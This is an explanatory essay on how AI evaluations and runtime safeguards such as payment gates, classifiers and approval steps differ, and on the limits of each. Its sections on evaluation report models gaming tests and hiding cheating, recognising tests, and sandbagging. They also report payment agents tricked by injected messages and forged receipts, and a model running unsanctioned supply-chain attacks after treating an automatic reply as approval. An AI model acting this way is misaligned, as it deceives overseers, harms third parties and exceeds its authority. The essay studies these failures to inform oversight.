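# AI evaluations and runtime safeguards: what each contributes to governance

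## How does evaluating an AI system differ from safeguarding it at runtime?

An AI evaluation is a structured test that produces a finding about what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its protections work. A runtime safeguard is any mechanism that can change what the system does while it is in use. Developers and governments rely on both to limit harm from AI.

A company might use an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to answer suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. Before the company gives the agent access to its bank account, someone evaluates the agent by testing it on a set of tasks. Once the agent is in use, a runtime safeguard called a gate, which is a program between the model and the bank, checks each payment before the money moves.

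In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) ran a test of this sort. They gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, small payments in a digital dollar and a fixed budget. Some sellers cheated by quoting more than the list price or asking for a second payment for data the agent had already bought. Three of the models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Across all 12, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Each result rests on a single run per model and task, and the researchers' company operates the gateway through which the models ran. All 52 duplicate payments went through, because the test was designed only to record them.

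*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) directly compares runs with and without the gate. It replayed 4,371 messages against 14 models in a simulated bank. People had written the messages in a public contest, with prize money, to trick a payment agent into paying the wrong recipient. Without the gate, any transfer the model requested went ahead. With it, a program first checked the request against a written policy that listed permitted recipients and maximum amounts. Where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the gate and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The models requested transfers about equally often in both conditions, and 25,370 runs with the gate still included a successful payment. The results call for caution because Uchibeke's company makes the gate, and because the gate and the scoring check recipients against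 the same list, so a working gate should let through roughly zero forbidden payments.

An evaluation tests a system on tasks a tester has chosen and produces a finding about many runs, such as that the model tends to pay twice when asked. A person then has to act on the finding, for example by picking another model or cutting the budget. Chen and colleagues recommend basing an agent's spending authority on its measured performance and adding receipt and price checks before payment. A runtime gate takes in one proposed payment, along with whatever records it can reach at that moment, and returns a decision on that payment. Software carries out the decision at once, even if nobody reads it.

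Another difference is that a tester running a benchmark usually has an answer key, whereas a safeguard on a deployed service has none and must rely on the policy and the facts available at the time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks an agent to cancel a reservation, which the agent does even though the airline's policy forbids it. A scorer with the answer key fails the run because the database should not have changed, but a second language model that reads only the polite conversation passes it.

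Those facts can change within a day. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI insurance agent that can settle claims on its own if the payout is under $5,000. The agent approves a $4,800 payout, but before the money is sent, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which only a senior reviewer can approve. The agent's approval was valid when given but no longer is. An earlier test can show how often the agent handles such cases badly, but only a check at the moment of payment can hold this payment. Some of the paper's authors have links to a vendor of such checks, though the example does not depend on any particular product.

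A runtime safeguard differs from an evaluation in that it can alter a live action. In practice, evaluation mostly comes before release and safeguarding after, but timing does not define the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines evaluations as systematic assessments "before or after deployment", and a company can retest its payments agent every month while the agent is in service.

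A gate can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of violations it fails to stop, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 10 break the company's policy, and the gate stops 9 of those 10 and 20 of the other 990. The miss rate is 10% and the false-block rate is about 2%. Even at that low false-block rate, 20 of the 29 payments the gate stopped were permitted, because permitted payments far outnumber violations.

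Uchibeke's gate blocked 148 transfers because of the recipient and let none through. Zero misses in 148 is a better figure than zero in 69,297 runs, because most of those runs never put a forbidden payment before the gate. The experiment gives no false-block rate, as Uchibeke points out, since every request in it came from an attack. Im's gates, tested on airline and retail tasks, did not significantly reduce forbidden changes to the database. In the runs Im traced, they also rejected valid requests, apparently because the summary they worked from left out the order status and the customer's authentication.

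### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. *Agent Money Benchmark* is a current example. *AgentDojo* (2024), an older one, has email and banking tasks into which its makers inserted attackers' instructions.

In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures interactively and change tactics as they go. Uchibeke's contest was red-teaming while it ran, and replaying its messages turned the results into a benchmark. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) notes that human red-teamers typically have no objective reference to compare a response against, so the findings depend more on judgement. Human red-teaming also costs more than benchmarking. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore suggests starting with inexpensive benchmarks and red-teaming where a score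 indicates serious potential for misuse.

Capability tests check whether a system can do something dangerous, and testers try to draw out its best performance. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, did this kind of testing on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A behavioural audit examines what a system tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. An auditor might put the payments agent through hundreds of invented situations and read the transcripts to see whether it lied to suppliers or hid mistakes. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this by using one model to play the users and tools and another to score the transcripts.

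Finally, evaluators can test the safeguards themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's red-teaming of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, alongside METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. *APort Vault* is also an evaluation of a safeguard, since it tested a gate without using it to protect anyone's money.

### Kinds of runtime safeguard

An input classifier checks inputs and can block them before they reach the model, and an output classifier can check and block what the model produces. Uchibeke encountered input classifiers by accident when model providers' own filters refused 582 of the runs, 538 of them addressed to GPT-6 Astra.

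Tool permissions limit what an agent may do with the software it can reach. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that enforces such limits. Its gateway intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and checks each request against written rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule for a refund tool. The stated requirement is that only a user named John may issue refunds, of $500 or less. The rule as written permits only amounts below $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500, which illustrates how false blocks can arise.

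An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. In the email example in *Auditable Agents* (2026), the software intercepts the send action, checks the draft against a data-handling policy, asks a human for approval if the settings require it, and writes a signed record whatever the outcome. Rate limits are cruder. An example setting from PolicyLayer, a vendor, limits a tool to 10 calls a minute per agent session. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists spending caps as similar controls and warns that stricter rules may also block harmless cases.

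Shutdown stops the agent altogether. In the AWS service, an operator could come close with one rule that forbids every tool, because a single active prohibition outweighs any permission, according to AWS. The model could still write text, but it could no longer make payments or send anything through the gateway. Every safeguard of this kind controls only the tool calls that pass through its checkpoint. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent able to run code may in principle bypass the checkpoint by calling a tool directly.

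An instruction in the model's prompt ("always ask before you pay") is weaker than any of these. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a hostile email can persuade the model that the instruction does not apply, whereas a check in the surrounding software runs whether or not the model is persuaded. Some of Uchibeke's attackers tried something similar by pasting in a forged receipt as proof that the bank had already verified the recipient. Seven of the 14 models sent money at least once because of it. With the gate in place, no such transfer went through, because the gate checked the recipient without relying on the conversation.

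### Koch's four artefacts

Organisations tend to confuse the rule they want, the mechanism that serves it and the proof that it worked. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) separates four things. The paper proposes a method and reports no experiment, but its vocabulary is useful and fits the payments agent well.

A governance objective is a norm, such as that nobody spends company money without proper authority. Technical controls are the mechanisms that serve it, such as restricted credentials, logs and approval steps. Runtime guardrails, another name for runtime safeguards, are the technical controls that intervene during execution by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent's orders above €5,000 wait for human approval. Assurance evidence is whatever later shows that a control existed, that it ran and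 what effect it had. For the €5,000 rule, that evidence is an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter.

Restricted credentials show why the middle two need separate names. If the agent never receives a password for the payroll system, that is a technical control, and a good one, but nothing has to intercept anything. And an objective can lack a guardrail entirely. Koch observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent has no meaningful runtime controls. Some objectives could not have one: Koch's purchasing agent must also rank suppliers fairly, and "fair" is too open-ended for a yes-or-no check before each action. (Which rules a safeguard can enforce has formal limits as well.)

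This scheme has no separate category for evaluation. Koch counts validation records as assurance evidence, so a test report and the gate's log belong to the same category. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) treats evaluation separately: evaluation covers what happened, governance what should happen, orchestration (the software that coordinates the agent's tools and permissions) what may happen now, and assurance how anyone can prove it later. The second scheme distinguishes findings from decisions more clearly, but the first makes clear that a gate also produces evidence every time it runs.

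### Software testing and runtime verification

Programmers made much the same distinction before AI agents existed. A software tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the correct one. The mechanism that decides whether the program passed is called a "test oracle", and the answer key in Im's benchmark is an example. Runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop, checks the program as it runs. Engineers formally specify a property, such as that the program must check whether a list has another item before taking it, and build a monitor that checks for violations. Like a test, the monitor covers only the executions that occur, so it cannot prove that the program is correct in general. But it observes the actual system in use and can trigger a correction.

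AI agents are hard both to evaluate and to safeguard at runtime. Testers can't list all the inputs an agent might receive, because those inputs are ordinary language. Payment limits are easy to specify for a runtime safeguard, but nobody has a formal specification of a good reply to a supplier.

### Cases that blur the line

AWS lets an administrator choose whether a rule is enforced or only logs its decisions. In logging mode, according to AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the policy engine records whether it would have allowed or denied a tool call but does not enforce that decision. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same choice for its prohibitions, which block in one deployment and log in another. A rule that only logs is a monitor, and it becomes part of a safeguard if a person or another program acts on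 its reports in time to change what the agent does.

AWS suggests using the logging mode to test policies, which amounts to evaluating the rule on live traffic. The log cannot capture how the agent reacts to being stopped. In the part of Uchibeke's experiment where the policy permitted no payments, the models often tried again after being blocked, and 4,960 runs produced 9,385 blocked transfer calls.

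Evaluation and safeguarding are also easy to confuse because one classifier can do both. The same language model can serve an evaluation by scoring a thousand test transcripts, whose results are tallied, and act as a runtime safeguard by screening a payments agent's outgoing email, which it can hold. If a company uses one classifier for both, the evaluation has the same blind spots as the safeguard. Human annotators in Im's study confirmed 11 runs in which an agent had made a forbidden change, and the standard AI judge passed at least 10 of them. A company that used that judge both to guard its service and to score the guard would see almost no violations. Uchibeke avoided this problem by counting the executed transfers directly. As a cross-check, two AI judges read the same transcripts, and one identified 99.1% of the confirmed forbidden transfers while the other identified 64.4%.

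An evaluation method sometimes can't be used as a runtime safeguard. Im's simplest scorer caught all 11 forbidden changes without an AI model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. That comparison requires an answer key, so no live service could use the scorer to block changes.

A test can also block a release automatically. A company might set up its software so that a new version of the payments agent cannot ship if it fails more than two of 80 tasks. This is an evaluation tied to a release rule, close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an if-then commitment. It blocks only a version that nobody is using yet, and once a version passes, the test cannot stop any payment that version makes. If the company reran the test every night and the software withdrew a failing version from service, the arrangement as a whole would be a runtime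 safeguard, although a slow one, because a bad payment at noon would clear long before the next test.

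## What can an evaluation show, and what can it not show?

A payments agent that passes 79 of 80 test tasks has shown that it can do those 79 tasks. Its owner also wants to know how badly it could behave when a clever fraudster writes to it, and how many of next year's invoices it will get wrong. Answering either question from the test result requires assumptions about the test, and much of the argument over AI evaluations is about whether those assumptions hold.

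### Lower and upper bounds on capability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it has that ability, and safeguards must at least be able to handle it. If the model fails, the tester learns only that it failed with these instructions, these tools and this budget. It might succeed with further training or better software around it, and nobody has a principled way to tell when a test has shown the most a model can do.

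Elicitation is the effort to draw out that best performance. Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, which asked models to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but treating the 5% as a ceiling would have understated its ability by a factor of 20.

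The same caution applies to current models. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, so Sol's failures don't establish the limit of what it can do.

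Lower bounds also need care. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, and no security staff were watching. The models therefore showed that they could take over this network from a better starting position than AISI had intended. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the general point with a quiz. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set, so the score may not predict how well the model does on them.

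Read strictly, the argument against an upper bound on a model's abilities would also rule out one on human abilities, yet people still make sensible judgements about what a burglar can do. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception, at least in principle, for misuse, where testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the chance to fine-tune it (train it further) on the dangerous task. If a skilled team with those advantages fails, an amateur with a chat window probably will too. This inference is weaker for a hostile state, and it no longer holds if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations fell short of the standard this exception requires.

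The exception does not cover a model that acts on its own initiative. Such a model might use abilities its testers never found, or deliberately do badly in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning may expose sandbagging where people have examples of good performance to train the model on, but nobody has such examples for a skill that no human possesses.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests of one model can give warning about the next. Developers look for precursors, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, but there may be too little time to act between the two, or both may appear together. A tester who had only Sol's results on Zero Energy would have seen only failures, yet the next generation of models succeeded every time. Partial progress in the failed runs might have given some warning, which is a reason to record more than pass or fail.

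Developers can take precautions without establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Under a rule that requires precautions when such capabilities cannot be ruled out, strong but incomplete results are enough to trigger action.

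Ruling out a capability is harder. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. By then, the model scored too close to the top on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to show the limits of its abilities. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They may well have been right, since they worked with the model, but such a small internal survey is weak evidence for a claim of very low risk.

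### How many clean runs are enough?

Other questions concern frequency. The payments agent obviously can pay the wrong supplier, and its owner wants to know how often it will.

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent test payments without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

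(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the failure rate were any higher, that many tests without a failure would occur less than one time in 20.

If a system completes 80 tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be nearly 4%. After 3,000 such tasks the upper bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million payments. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure, and a single failure raises that to about 4.7 million. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. The same formula applies to tests of safeguards. Uchibeke's gate missed none of 148 forbidden transfers, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on its miss rate.

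The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running one scenario 50 times provides weaker evidence than running 50 different scenarios, because the agent may handle that one scenario well every time and fail on a similar one. The formula also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. One of the AI judges in Uchibeke's study caught only 64.4% of the forbidden transfers. With that judge, 3,000 apparently clean trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1,550 in a million, instead of 1,000.

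The assumption that the tests resemble real use is the hardest to check. If 1% of real invoices arrive in a layout the test never included, and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong, that makes 2,000 failures in a million payments, which is twice the bound. Another 3 million tests without that layout would not reveal any of these failures. A fraudster can push the failure rate higher still by searching for a layout that the agent gets wrong and sending only invoices that use it.

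Stamatis and Hull (2026) raise this problem for mental health, where existing safety evaluations rely mainly on small, simulated test sets, and nobody knows how the wording in them relates to what real users write. They repeated four published tests and then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with an AI built for mental health support. (Stamatis works for a vendor, Slingshot AI.) Using real conversations removes much of the doubt about whether the test resembles actual use, but even 20,000 conversations without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 150 in a million.

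According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, before releasing a model the company takes de-identified conversations from real use and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the replies from software tools. These replies can contain inconsistencies, and a model that detects them may behave differently than it would in real use.

An adversarial audit is designed to find failures, so its failure rate will usually be much higher than the rate in ordinary use. For this reason, Anthropic advises caution with the frequencies from its own audits. It adds that differences between models may partly reflect which model the auditors had tuned their scenarios to. Such an audit is good at showing that a failure can happen, which makes it a lower-bound test of behaviour.

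### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, illustrates this with an example from biology. A paper reports that a drug suppresses the production of a protein, based on evidence that treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster, so the measurement can be accurate and still not support the claim.

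In AI, there is often a gap between what a score measures and what "safe" means. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The post defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including both the likelihood and the severity of that harm. The results help Anthropic decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it and what to work on in the next round of safety training. A test with poor construct validity can therefore lead to the wrong safeguard.

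A refusal rate can make an unhelpful model look safe. On a test of 100 messages from people who are thinking about suicide, a model that declines to discuss the subject would get a perfect score for refusing all 100, but none of those people would hear where to find help. Anthropic counts that as a failure in itself, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and withholds the operational details, but a refusal count gives no credit for that.

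One remedy is to test harmless requests alongside harmful ones and score both kinds of error. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for a grant programme, asks applicants to do this and to state exactly what counts as a pass. Anthropic's self-harm tests of December 2025 included benign questions, such as ones about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones, such as requests for fiction. Some of the tests were what Anthropic calls "single-turn", meaning each case was one message with no earlier conversation. Ryan reports that the November post warns about relying on such cases, because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

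Biological risk is harder to test for because the harm takes laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that existing tests arguably miss the physical obstacles to making a weapon and do not provide strong evidence that a language model can enable an amateur to make one. Epoch AI nonetheless thinks Anthropic was largely justified in activating its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, a stricter set of safeguards, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible. That seems right, since even a test that only partly measures a danger can justify adding a safeguard, though it would be weak grounds for leaving one out.

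### One model, three scores

Scoring rules can change a result as much as the choice of tasks can. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate drops to half. The figure does not measure how long the model can keep running, a confusion that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against.

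When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which put Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

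METR regards none of the three scores as a robust measurement. Marking every cheat as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting cheats as successes treats skill at beating the test as skill at writing software. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the wording could change the score too.

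METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may be sound, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

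Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating in cyber evaluations attempted it. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A tester who does not look for cheating may therefore count it as success, which would make even the lower bound wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

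Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters if the model then behaves differently, as a driver might on seeing a police car.

Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found this awareness in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, so the audit can detect awareness even when the model doesn't mention a test. A second model counts the transcript only if the awareness seems connected to a concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether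 the audit made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

In an OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about a test's purpose) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. One might expect the opposite, since a model that knows it is being observed has a reason to behave well. OpenAI suggests that models' beliefs about the test's purpose help explain the gap. Perhaps a model that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle is more willing to get around it. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test still helped to rank models even though its absolute rates did not match those in real use. This is one company's study of its own models, but it counts against the view that models' awareness of being tested makes such tests worthless.

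A model that hides its faults well is harder to evaluate. Redwood Research argues that a clean alignment assessment (a check for harmful aims or conduct) should lower estimates of the risk only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment. Suppose evaluators estimate before testing that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 1% if the assessment catches nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 8% if it catches two in ten.

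Nobody knows how often evaluations catch concerning behaviours in advanced models, and there is at least one reported miss. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour round of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before its staff could use the model in agentic tools. The tests did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later during monitored internal use.

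METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices clumsy cheating and concealment would probably notice worse. If later models misbehave much less openly, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. METR adds that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

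### The bare model and the deployed system

Customers use a model together with the safeguards and instructions around it. Testers can examine the model with those protections removed or the whole system as sold, and the two tests measure different things.

Earlier in 2026, several AI systems attacked real outside targets when their testers had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether Astra would do the same. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, to simulate the entire scenario with language models, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI built to block dangerous cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

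Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer cases and saw no full attack in any of them. Astra would typically choose software that outsiders maintained, write malicious code for it and make up identities under which to send the code to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI then stated more plainly, in the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger this behaviour, that anything not listed was out of scope, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

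The 29.2% is AISI's estimate of how often Astra attempts an attack in its test scenarios, not how often Astra attacks somebody in users' sessions. For an attack to get through in ordinary use, a session must resemble those scenarios, Astra must attempt the attack, and the safeguards must miss it. If, hypothetically, one session in 10,000 resembled the scenarios and the safeguards missed one attempt in 10, about three sessions in a million would end in an attack. AISI's test does not provide the real figure or show that the classifiers work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour and that sandboxing (isolating the agent from other systems) and monitoring may also be needed.

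The main limitation AISI names is that Astra may have acted as it did because it detected the simulation. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

For people who deploy agents, the details may be more useful than the headline rate. Clear limits on scope helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. Astra often asked permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated that as approval. A company that leaves an agent running unattended should make sure no automatic reply can be mistaken for approval.

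OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Its system card for Astra (the report a developer publishes with a new model) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both findings can be true, because one model may be more careful than the other with a spreadsheet but more reckless in a hacking exercise. Neither ranking shows that one model is safer overall.

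Testing only the deployed system can also mislead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, reports that the programming interface, which most evaluators used, returned a refusal for flagged prompts. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and the article notes that the coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log. A score that includes these refusals and substitutions is the relevant one for a customer choosing a product, but it probably understates what Fable 5 itself can do, and someone who stole the weights would face none of the filters.

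Evaluators therefore need to say which configuration they tested. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the report on Zero Energy, states in its abstract that the safeguards were off and that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

### What developers' reports claim

Developers publish evaluation reports to support a decision that a model is safe enough to release. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, even though their models often score well on tests of dangerous knowledge. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* cites OpenAI's claim that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, although its tests suggested that the models outperformed human experts. OpenAI may have had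 good grounds for the claim, but it did not say what they were or which result would have changed its mind.

More than a year later, critics still make the second complaint. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi asks what biology score would have led Anthropic to declare that Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed the next capability threshold, the level at which the company has said stronger safeguards are required. He finds no answer for biology or cyber. He agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology and thinks its judgements are usually good, but he objects that readers cannot check a judgement when they don't know what would have reversed it.

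Thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that its model had not met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic stated that its internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI progress. Thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The interval includes 2, so the estimate does not rule out a doubling. He also relies on a METR figure of about 1.9, which weakens his case because it refers to a newer internal model. By his account, Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

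*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, objects to sweeping claims about alignment based on tests of everyday tasks. AISI's result gives this objection some support, because Astra did well in OpenAI's office simulations but badly in a setting they did not cover.

OpenAI says its decisions draw on far more than fixed test scores, including observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. It also accepts that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A wider range of evidence helps, since one method may reveal a fault that another misses. But it does not answer the complaint about missing reasoning, because outsiders still need to know how the company weighed the evidence and what finding would have stopped the release.

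## Which rules can a runtime safeguard enforce?

A runtime safeguard acts on the real system, so it doesn't depend on a test resembling ordinary use. But it has to decide whether to allow each action based only on what has happened so far, so there are some rules that no safeguard can enforce. The company with the payments agent can use a safeguard to enforce a spending cap, but not a rule that every payment eventually gets a confirmation.

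Most work on this question is theoretical. Computer scientists proved the main results between 2000 and 2012, for idealised programs. The papers that apply these results to AI agents are preprints from 2026, and most propose designs without testing them.

### Rules with a definite moment of violation

The basic result dates from 2000, when Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it if it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work like this, and so do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation of it happens at some definite point in the sequence of actions, after which nothing can put things right. (The term is decades old and does not mean that the rule makes anything safe.)

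"Never pay more than the cap" is a safety property. If the cap is $500 and the agent pays $600, that payment breaks the rule, and no later action changes that. A gate that compares each amount with the cap can stop such a payment before the money moves.

A runtime safeguard can't enforce the rule "Every payment eventually gets a confirmation." Suppose the agent paid a supplier on Monday and no confirmation has arrived by Friday. The agent hasn't broken the rule, because the confirmation could still come on Saturday, and the same is true a year later. Since a violation is never certain, there is no point at which the safeguard should step in. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A mechanism can stop the seller from doing anything except serve that customer, but it can't make the seller serve, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

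The proof relies on the fact that the mechanism can observe only one run of the program, up to the present step. If the run so far would be unacceptable were the program to stop now, the mechanism has to reject it, even if a later step would have repaired it. The mechanism also has to reject every forbidden run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act. Only safety properties meet both conditions.

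A single run must also be able to satisfy or break the rule on its own, which excludes many rules about secrets. Suppose the agent reads a confidential bid of $9,000 from one supplier and then offers a rival $8,900. It may have used the bid, or it may have reached that figure independently. Finding out requires running the agent again with a different bid to see whether the offer changes. A tester can do that, but a gate can check only the run that actually happens.

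Designers address this by enforcing a stricter rule, for example that the agent may not negotiate with anyone after reading a rival's bid. This rule prevents the leak, as would a rule forbidding every action, but it also blocks negotiations in which the agent would not have used the bid. Schneider warns that such drawbacks can be significant.

Even for a safety property, the guarantee fails if the program can bypass the mechanism or tamper with it. Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message. For an AI agent with a web browser, that would include typing the file's contents into a form on a website.

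### Holding actions back

Some mechanisms can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can hold back a doubtful action, let the program continue as if the action had gone through, and release it once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases similarly apply a group of changes together or not at all.

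This is enough to enforce a simple version of the confirmation rule. When the agent proposes a payment, the automaton holds it. If a manager then confirms it, the automaton releases the payment and the confirmation together. If no confirmation comes, the payment never leaves the system.

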